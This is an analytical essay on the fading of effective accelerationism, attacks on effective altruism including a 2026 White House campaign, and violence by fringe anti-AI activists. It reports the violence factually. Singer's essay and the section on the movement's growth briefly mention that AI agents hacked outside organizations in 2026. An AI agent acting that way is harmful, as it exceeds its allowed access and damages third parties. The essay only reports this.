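By 2026 the label had largely disappeared from X (formerly Twitter) and from tech podcasts, though this is based on observers' impressions because nobody has published a count of how many people use it. One plausible reason is that the label no longer set anyone apart. Adding "e/acc" to a username in early 2023 marked a person as a rebel, but it was harder to seem like one once the vice president held similar views. AI had also become an ordinary product and a threat to some engineers' jobs.

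People who think e/acc won can point to 2025, when the federal government gave up most of Biden's approach to AI safety. They can also point to cultural evidence, such as Maréchal's complaint that the belief in an AI that will solve all of humanity's problems has spread beyond the fringes of the tech industry. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that in September 2026 an account linked to the Pentagon posted that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country".

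The midterm elections in November 2026 make this victory look incomplete. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and that the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The super PACs dispute that they lost, but White (2026) replies in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that their many victories came in races they were always going to win. White's figures combine the two industries, and The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Still, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by the AI super PACs lost.

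E/acc also wanted more than weak regulation. Its supporters wanted open-source AI that no small group of companies controlled, but the most capable models still come from a few companies that keep them closed. They wanted the public to admire builders again, but Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, an article by 404 Media, describes their ally in the White House as a decelerationist. So the movement more or less died, and the part of its program that succeeded was the part that wealthy investors also wanted.

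### Did e/acc harden?

The movement's beliefs became less extreme as it spread. In 2022 its founders declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they didn't mind if machines succeeded humans. A year later Andreessen wrote that the combination of technology and markets "may be the most pro-human thing there is". By 2026 the donors were asking for a federal law. But these positions came from different people, so they are weak evidence that Verdon or anyone else became more moderate.

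Opinion within the movement doesn't seem to have narrowed, though nobody surveyed it. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants of the label in late 2023. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc supported work on making AI reliable, while other supporters treated safety research as the enemy.

E/acc had almost no boundaries. Malcolm Collins, who promotes higher birth rates and sought allies in the movement, told Dodds that it didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations, so there was nothing to expel anyone from. Individuals could still shut critics out. According to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel criticized the manifesto.

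The movement's tactics moved from memes to parties to campaign spending, all of it lawful. The spending was more powerful than the memes but no harsher. The movement's language, however, became harsher in 2023. Verdon repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult", which put off some AI builders who might have agreed with the movement about regulation. One businessman called e/acc itself a cult.

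### Politics and money

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) might have developed even without outside criticism. Roose notes that its opposition to regulation was standard among libertarians in tech, and that transhumanists had resisted limits on technology long before. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and e/acc as a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses.

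The movement's promoters also had obvious commercial motives. Andreessen Horowitz had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and Disconnect suggests that AI took crypto's place when the crypto boom collapsed. The encyclopedia entry on the manifesto cites a New York Times report that Biden's proposed tax on billionaires led Andreessen to switch his support to Trump. Verdon's company makes hardware for AI and cosponsored the nightclub party.

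Self-interest probably explains the investors' support. A call to regulate AI threatens both their money and their pride, so it's impossible to tell from an angry essay which mattered. Self-interest explains the early members less well. Verdon couldn't openly promote his company while posting under a pseudonym, and Asparouhova points out that many of the technologists who took up e/acc had nothing to do with AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and is a critic of the movement, also thinks it was a response to moral judgment from effective altruists. But he adds that it comforted highly paid researchers who were automating other people's jobs, so guilt and financial interest are hard to separate in his account.

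### Who was insular?

E/acc's founders would say that this question singles out the wrong movement. They thought the tech world had become a monoculture in which fear of the future was the only respectable opinion. Andreessen made a similar charge in June 2023, warning that "a small and isolated coterie" was deciding what AI systems would be allowed to output.

They had a point about effective altruists, many of whom shared houses, parties and donors in the Bay Area, which are good conditions for group polarization. But that doesn't mean hostility to AI came from a small social circle. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters in the 2026 midterms called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many were probably thinking of electricity bills or jobs, and few can have belonged to effective altruist circles.

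E/acc was at least as closed to disagreement about AI, its main concern. Its members met in late-night chats with people who already shared their frustrations. In one informal Twitter poll, they split about evenly between left and right. They could fairly cite this as a sign of political diversity, but everyone who answered as an effective accelerationist had already made up their mind about AI.

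## What have years of attack done to effective altruism?

Academics have accused effective altruists of serving the rich, the movement has paid people to find its faults, and since September 2026 the American government has treated it as an enemy. This criticism has changed some of the movement's spending and may have made more members reluctant to use its name. There is little sign that it has made their views more extreme, though the government's campaign is so recent that its effects are hard to separate from those of other developments in AI.

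### The TESCREAL critique

People on the left had complained about effective altruism for years, but Crary (2021) wrote in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that it had "mostly gotten a pass". Crary, a philosopher, objects that ranking charities by measured results favors small, countable improvements over political movements that attack the causes of poverty. Effective altruists reply that they fund political change too. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists campaigns to build more housing and to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides. But the movement's donors were funding housing campaigns years before Crary's essay, so that work wasn't a concession to it.

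In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the much broader charge that effective altruism and the other six ideologies in their TESCREAL acronym descend from eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society, and Gebru and Torres see the later movements as heirs to the hope of engineering a better kind of human. The movements share members and donors, as well as a belief that superhuman AI will decide humanity's future, whether they dread it or welcome it. In Gebru and Torres's view, that belief attracted the money for the labs now racing to build it, while workers and minorities suffer from existing systems. They would rather have engineers build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can test whether a machine meant to do everything is safe.

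Some of the evidence supports the critics. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with close ties to the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. So people who worried about AI helped fund one of the companies that built it. In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work on existential risk had shaped the movement, apologized for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email.

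Most replies to the critique object to grouping these movements under one label. In 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, compared the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory. In a 2024 article for *Asterisk*, a magazine that has received money from the movement's donors, Ozy Brennan objected that the label groups people who disagree about most of the important questions. A movement with ugly origins can also be right about malaria. But the point about testing doesn't depend on that history, and arguing over who belongs in the group doesn't answer it.

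Torres used to be much closer to the people in the bundle. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), Torres recalls strongly disagreeing in 2019 when a colleague at a Cambridge research center called effective altruism "the devil". Torres now calls it "a dangerous cult", a label that gives members an easy excuse to stop reading.

Members learned something new from at least one of Torres's attacks. Effective Ventures, the umbrella organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for what Torres puts at $18.5 million. Torres says that most of the community found out only because Torres tweeted about it. Members then argued about the purchase at length on the EA Forum, and in 2024 Effective Ventures put the house up for sale. By then the FTX scandal had damaged the organization's finances and reputation,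 so Torres's criticism was at most one of the reasons for the decision to sell.

### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 the movement's own organizers held a contest for the best criticism of effective altruism. It drew 341 entries and paid out $120,000. The top prizes went to people who found problems in the calculations of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and in a well-known method of forecasting AI progress.

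Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought effective altruists were too comfortable with the wrong kind of criticism. In an essay that summer, he wrote that psychiatrists will nod along while a speaker denounces their whole profession, because nobody in the room has to do anything about it. They get angry if someone tells them that a particular treatment they use doesn't work. By the same reasoning, effective altruists can happily agree that they are too rich or too fond of numbers, since no particular person is to blame and no particular project has to stop.

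A group of anonymous members made almost the opposite complaint in January 2023. Their long post, *Doing EA Better*, argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a correction to a spreadsheet, and resists "deep" criticism that would require large changes. The contest fits this description fairly well, since the top prizes went to technical work. Still, both complaints imply that critics will have a hard time if their criticism threatens someone powerful. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had described such trouble in 2021, when they criticized the field of existential risk. They wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing, and they worried about losing funding.

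Specific criticism sometimes worked anyway. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group within the movement, pointed out that GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of deworming children ignored signs that the benefits fade. GiveWell agreed, said that fixing the problem might lower its estimate of the programs' value by 10% to 30%, and paid the institute $20,000.

Another contest entry, published at the end of August 2022, warned that depending on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune gave the movement a conflict of interest. FTX collapsed about ten weeks later. The contest rewarded people for pointing out problems but didn't require anyone to fix them.

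### The campaign of September 2026

Several of Trump's allies have attacked effective altruism. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, writes that the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had been arguing against it for several years. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic balked at the Pentagon's demand to use its AI without restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked "defective altruism". In May, a Breitbart columnist accused effective altruists of using scare tactics to hand control of AI to "globalists".

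The September campaign followed a week of alarming news. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on September 8, and his warning about AI went viral. Dario Amodei then published an essay urging the labs to pace their work. Chip stocks fell. On Monday, September 14, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers".

At about the same time, a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" with a picture of Trump raising a fist, and the White House shared the post. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations linked to the movement. By September 17, Gold (2026) was reporting in *Behind the Trump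 administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy. That Saturday, Trump promised not to hinder the AI industry and said he would create an "AI Force".

The next week, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to real debates among members about whether shrimp can suffer. The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The memo listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital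 minds, but did not tie any of them to Dario Amodei. Months earlier, officials had advised Anthropic's staff against seeking a meeting with the president, because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

The memo is close to pure stigma, since no evidence about AI could rebut the charge of caring too much about shrimp. Like the TESCREAL critique by Gebru and Torres, which has the opposite politics, it traces connections between people and encourages readers to distrust everyone connected. Gebru and Torres, at least, also argue about how engineers should build AI. Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit much wider worries about AI before they lead to laws.

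### Who posted the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the attacks on social media. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, as well as attacks on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Versions of these attacks had long existed, but each spiked right after Coxon's resignation.

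Many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or the industry's political groups, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston concludes that such insiders were responsible for much of the backlash. But some frequent posters had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wingers who think fears about AI are just industry hype.

Johnston has a stake in the answer, having founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies. Johnston picked the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so the analysis can show who was loud but not how many other people agreed with them. The simultaneous spikes don't prove coordination either, since everyone was reacting to the same news. Johnston also concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded.

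### Objections from the right and the left

Many critics had their own reasons for opposing effective altruism. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), first published in the magazine *Compact* in July, before the campaign, argues that people are right to love their own daughter more than a stranger on the other side of the world, and that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect of evolution.

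This is an old and serious objection to impartial ethics, but few effective altruists are that strictly impartial. Someone who earns $60,000 and pledges 10% gives away $6,000 and can spend the other $54,000 on the people they love. Conservative criticism continued into December with *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column on the website Townhall.

On the left, Futrelle thinks the movement's excesses are far worse than its fear of AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism a justification for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's elite wanted to build. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) finds that effective altruists increasingly fund other effective altruists. Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist who trained in international development, points out in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective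 altruism' for moral laundering* (2026) that effective altruists didn't invent cost-effective philanthropy. Some critics miss the early movement. *The sad decline of effective altruism* praises its work on global poverty and laments that it later became entangled with cults.

One critic thinks that effective altruists care too much about distant strangers, and another thinks that they no longer care enough. These critics could both have a point, so their disagreement doesn't show that the movement has the balance about right, though members may be tempted to think so. Jacobin's complaint is easier to check than most, because anyone can add up the grants. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development has received much more money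 than AI for many years. That only partly answers the complaint, which is about who receives the money and how that is changing.

### How effective altruists responded

Anthropic's leaders had started keeping their distance from the movement before the campaign. Curi and Caputo cite a 2025 interview in which Daniela Amodei said, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". The campaign gave the company's leaders another reason to stay away. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors were unlikely to welcome a label that the president's allies were attacking.

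Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essay about a child drowning in a shallow pond helped inspire the movement, embraced the label. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026), published on October 20, credits donors who follow GiveWell's advice with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Singer also argues that effective altruists were right about AI, since they warned a decade ago that it might not do what people want, and in 2026 AI agents hacked outside organizations.

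Singer hit back at the administration too, contrasting the movement's record with Trump's cuts to foreign aid. But Singer also wrote, "I am not an AI doomer," so the essay was combative without being extreme. The essay cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. That may be true, but Futrelle writes that the vast majority of Americans have never heard of effective altruism, and people who learn about it are probably friendlier to it than others would be.

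Olvera, who first went to one of the movement's conferences in 2017, thinks many members said nothing. People outside the movement heard mainly from its "doomers", whom Olvera calls a loud minority. One wing of AI safety puts the chance of human extinction above 50%, but Olvera suspects that more of its members privately think the chance is smaller and sound certain to get people to act. Many people who work on things like chips and cybersecurity would rather not be called "AI safety". These are impressions from Olvera's own circles, but if they are right, a researcher who studied only effective altruists' posts from that autumn would overestimate how defiant and frightened they were.

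Olvera's essay also shows how an attack can turn members against each other. Olvera defends the movement partly by blaming its most alarmed wing for the bad publicity. PauseAI did roughly the same when it kept its distance from Stop AI, although in effective altruism's case nobody has expelled anyone.

The Centre for Effective Altruism saw an opportunity. Robinson told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and that the movement could explain itself better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, liked that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". At the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October, a Canadian nonprofit worker called effective altruism "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Many members would probably agree, and those who do may find it easier to hear criticism of their beliefs.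 But AFP interviewed people who had chosen to attend the movement's conference a month into the campaign, so its interviews left out anyone the attacks had driven away.

### Growth before and after

"We're on an up right now," Robinson said, pointing to attendance in New York, though AFP's article gives no figure for it. The detailed counts show a recovery that began well before the campaign.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) estimates that pledges grew about 40% more slowly in 2023 and 2024 than in the three years before, partly because the whole movement was growing more slowly. About 900 people took its 10% pledge in 2024. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that about 1,100 more took it in 2025, bringing the total to 10,000. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* reports that new 10% pledges grew by 24% that year and trial pledges by 43%.

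Other measures followed a similar pattern. Use of the EA Forum fell steadily from early 2023 through 2024, according to *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025). In 2025, the number of people who logged in rose by 1%. The Centre for Effective Altruism aimed to increase engagement with its programs by 7.5% to 10% that year, and engagement grew by 20% to 25%. A campaign that began in September 2026 cannot have caused any of this earlier growth.

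Figures for the whole of 2026 will also be easy to misread. Giving What We Can had already planned for about 1,500 new pledges that year, 400 more than in 2025, so reaching that total would not show that the campaign had any effect. A better test would compare the months after the campaign began with the same months of 2025, because pledging is seasonal. If new pledges were up 40% on the previous year both before and after September, the campaign made no visible difference. If they were up 40% before and 80% after, the attention may have helped.

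Public opinion moved toward the movement's view of AI. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year, and Singer cites a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI is developing. This doesn't show that the campaign backfired, because the surge began with Coxon's resignation, before the Pentagon's post, and people can worry about AI without having any opinion of effective altruists.

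### Has the movement hardened?

Members had been giving AI risk increasing priority for years before the campaign, so a further rise in the next survey would prove little on its own. Prominent members have sounded moderate since September. Singer denied being a doomer, and Robinson said that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". But people defending a movement to outsiders have an obvious reason to sound moderate, so these statements are weak evidence of what members believe.

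Effective altruists still disagree in public, which is evidence against hardening. Olvera points out that William MacAskill, a cofounder of the movement, was disappointed by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI. Some members have instead come to accept the movement's turn toward AI. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference, told AFP that the turn had at first been "a little bit off-putting", but said, "I was totally wrong about it."

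Future surveys may miss part of this disagreement. Olvera thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement with its own recruitment, and that many newcomers join it without caring about effective altruism. If the members most worried about AI left for that movement, their departure would make effective altruism look calmer.

If anything, the movement's boundaries have loosened. Attendance at the Centre for Effective Altruism's virtual events rose from 1,230 in 2024 to 2,630 in 2025, and the centre wants to grow faster. Jacobin reports that Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud. The hire caused considerable uproar. A movement tightening its boundaries to protect its reputation would be unlikely to hire her, although one small organization doesn't represent the rest. The movement's tactics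 haven't become noticeably harsher either, since the public response described here consisted of essays, interviews and conferences.

If the movement changes over the next year, events other than the attacks could explain it. Torres expects Anthropic's stock market debut to bring the movement many billions of dollars because of the company's old ties to it. New money had already started to arrive. Coefficient Giving has relied mainly on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the amount it moved from new partners. With more money, the movement can hire more people and hold more conferences even if the president dislikes it. Members who saw AI agents hack outside organizations also had good reason to become more confident in their warnings, even without the Pentagon's insults.

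Comparing parts of the movement could help separate these causes. News about AI should mostly affect interest in AI, while stigma around the name "effective altruism" could hurt everything that carries it, including pledges to fight malaria. If courses on AI safety filled up while pledges fell, the campaign probably damaged the name. If both grew, the administration may have given effective altruism useful publicity, or the movement's donors may have had more money.

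## Did outside criticism play a part in violence by AI activists?

Outside criticism probably didn't play much part. Since 2022, the authorities have linked people from the edges of the rationalist and pause movements to several killings, an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff and the firebombing of its chief executive's home. There is little sign that ridicule or argument from opponents set off any of these. There is more evidence that fear of catastrophe, quarrels with former allies, isolation and mental illness contributed, in combinations that differed from case to case. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and many of the allegations have yet to come to trial.

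### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz who joined the Bay Area rationalists in the 2010s. The group shared the rationalists' fear of AI and added strict veganism and a belief that one should never give in to a threat. LaSota fell out with the community's main organizations and accused them of betraying their principles. In November 2019, LaSota and three others protested in masks at a retreat held by one of those organizations, the Center for Applied Rationality, and police arrested all four.

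Six people have died in events linked to the group. In November 2022, tenants allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword in Vallejo, California, and Lind shot and killed one of them. Weeks later, someone killed the parents of another member in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, an attacker stabbed Lind to death. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland and group member Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shootout in Vermont.

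Prosecutors have charged Teresa Youngblut, who was driving Bauckholt's car, with murdering Maland. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. As of July 2026 the court had set no hearing, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). LaSota faces federal gun charges in Maryland and will represent herself, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

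The Zizians are the best candidate for a group hardened partly by outside hostility. The rationalists became outsiders to them after the two groups split, and some rationalists shunned them and published warnings about them. But the feud came before most of the warnings, and the violence wasn't aimed at rationalists or AI companies. Lind was in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the first attack. Conflict and isolation explain the violence better than criticism does.

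Police pressure is harder to rule out. Officers had watched Youngblut and Bauckholt for six days before the shooting, after the pair drew attention at a motel by wearing black tactical clothing and carrying a gun. Youngblut's lawyer says the traffic stop lasted 36 minutes and that agents forcibly ordered the two out of the car. Federal investigators say Youngblut then fired without warning. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to yield to a threat may be especially dangerous to stop. But the pair were armed before they drew police attention, and questioning armed people is not criticism of their ideas about AI.

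### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner helped found Stop AI after Holly Elmore expelled him from PauseAI. In November 2025, he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, who had refused him access to the group's money. A colleague remembered him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Stop AI expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers.

On November 21, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. The same day, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place, because callers had told the police that he was threatening to "murder people" at its offices. No attack followed. He was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman, so accounts of his intentions come from other people.

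The quarrel inside Stop AI was the immediate trigger, if his colleagues' account is right. His beliefs seem to have mattered too. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* describes him as increasingly afraid of AI and angry that the group wasn't moving faster. Wynd Kaufmyn, another organizer, said he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". Stop AI called his behavior "volatile" and "erratic", but nobody has reported a diagnosis. He became isolated only after the quarrel, when he lost his place in the group he had founded.

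Police had also arrested him in February 2025 for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office, and he missed a court hearing in that case around the time he vanished. The prosecution may have added to the strain. But his colleagues remembered him complaining about slow progress, which suggests that the public was indifferent rather than hostile.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a lit bottle of fuel at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to the top of the driveway gate. About an hour and a half later, a man with a jug of kerosene struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt. The authorities say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, carried out both attacks and told security guards at the headquarters that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

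The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists the state charges, which also include arson and possession of a destructive device. Federal prosecutors brought two more charges, one carrying up to 20 years in prison. The defendant pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors have to show they have enough evidence for a trial.

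There is strong evidence that he believed a catastrophe was coming. In the federal *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) writes that police found him carrying a document with a section about "our impending extinction" and a list of AI executives' names and addresses. The document allegedly said that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. In January, he had told Longview Investigations, a team making a podcast series about AI, that his fears came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, all prominent advocates of AI safety.

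In the published account of that interview, Moreno-Gama mentions opponents of AI safety only to say that the advocates' points mostly "didn't have very good responses from the other side". He doesn't seem to have complained that anyone had insulted him or people like him. The parts of the document that Villalobos describes don't mention attacks on the movement either, though she left out whatever she didn't need to justify an arrest. The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruists can't have influenced him, because it began five months later. Outside criticism may have reached him in ways nobody has reported, but it isn't in the public record of his motives.

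Altman had faced harsh criticism, and *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of him and OpenAI a few days before the attack. But prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama spent weeks planning, getting a gun and renting a car, so the article probably didn't give him the idea.

His mental health is in dispute. His lawyers say that he is autistic, began seeing a psychiatrist in February, and has more than one diagnosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The court heard in July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense wasn't seeking that for the time being. His parents also described a recent mental illness crisis in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health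 Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

Prosecutors pointed to the planning and complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. At the bail hearing, the judge accepted that the suspect might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in jail as a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The podcast's host thought he sounded like "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old", but the interview took place before he started seeing the psychiatrist, so it is weak evidence of his mental state in April. Illness and belief can both be part of the explanation, because a person in a psychotic episode still has to be afraid of something, and he had been afraid of AI for some time.

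He was more isolated from the movement than from other people. He had a job at a pizzeria, college classes, a church and a family trying to get him treatment. But he posted only 34 messages in about two years on PauseAI's public Discord server, and he never went to an event. It isn't certain that he acted alone. In June, Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call could easily have been innocent.

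### How the groups responded

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence. PauseAI said that none of the suspect's 34 messages on its server explicitly called for violence, but that moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he had written on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI banned him when it heard the news. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

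Moreno-Gama had earlier joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. He gave the clearest warning to one of the podcast's reporters, who had seen his question and sent him a private message. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive.

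Like PauseAI's earlier break with Stop AI's founders, these bans and expulsions tightened the groups' boundaries to keep tactics mild. The groups were also facing outside criticism, as some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" and used the firebombing to portray the whole movement as extremist. Here the violence caused the criticism, and the groups responded by condemning violence more loudly. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

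A drawback of strict boundaries is that a group can't restrain someone it has banned. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody "urging restraint". Moreno-Gama went quiet on Stop AI's forum as soon as he learned the rule, and Kirchner disappeared within days of losing his place in the group.

That doesn't mean the groups should have kept them. Kirchner reportedly gave up on nonviolence even after spending more than a year in an organization committed to it. But because he was a member, his colleagues knew him well enough to notice the change and call the police. Nobody in the movement knew Moreno-Gama that well.

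### Do predictions of extinction invite violence?

Critics of the pause movement think its leaders share the blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if someone turns to extreme action after hearing that extinction is imminent. She thinks young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radicalized even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. After Kirchner disappeared, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* made a similar case about how abstract fears become threats against real people. Critics also cite a 2023 *Time* essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centers. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, but a reader in a crisis could miss the distinction between that and violence by individuals.

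Almost everyone who fears AI is peaceful. Polling suggests that more than 150 million American adults see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and only a handful of attackers are known. The belief is therefore a very poor predictor of violence, but it could still make a few people violent. If it did so to one in every ten million people who came to fear extinction, there would be 15 attackers among 150 million believers, enough to be a concern even though nearly all believers would be harmless.

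A better reply is that people shouldn't withhold a true warning because someone might react to it violently. If an engineer finds that a dam is about to fail, nobody would want the engineer to keep quiet in case a frightened resident attacks the dam's owner. If AI could kill everyone, silence would be far more dangerous than a few attackers. Altman has accepted part of this. Hours after the attack, he wrote in a blog post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

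This reply defends only warnings that people sincerely believe and state with the confidence they have. If some members of the AI safety movement sound more certain than they are, as Olvera suspects, the dam engineer example doesn't justify the extra certainty. The reply also doesn't justify treating the people who run AI companies as murderers. An activist can honestly say that AI might kill everyone, say how uncertain that is, and give the listener something lawful to do about it.

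The argument that activists use against violence also matters. Many say violence wouldn't work, since other people would take over the company and the public would turn against the cause. That is probably true, and Moreno-Gama seemed to agree in January. When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much of a dent. But he was also interested in how many people had excused Mangione. A flat rule against hurting people still applies when someone comes to expect better results from violence, for example by inspiring imitators, while an objection based on results does not.

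Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is a mistake to lump regulation campaigners together with violent extremists. He thinks the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and that dismissing AI's opponents as technophobes could drive some people on the fringe to do the same. Of the arguments about these cases, his comes closest to blaming outsiders, and Kirchner's impatience partly fits it. But the government also hanged Luddites and sent soldiers against them, and harsh, indiscriminate repression is a much better-supported cause of violence than being ignored.

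### What a radical flank does to its moderate neighbors

PauseAI has reason to worry that people will blame it for what others do. A radical flank could make a whole movement look dangerous, or make the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested these possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022).

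Participants read about a moderate group and about another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the descriptions of the other group varied in whether it had a radical agenda or used radical tactics, such as destroying property. When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect. So PauseAI should look more moderate because Stop AI has blocked doors, not because Stop AI demands a permanent ban.

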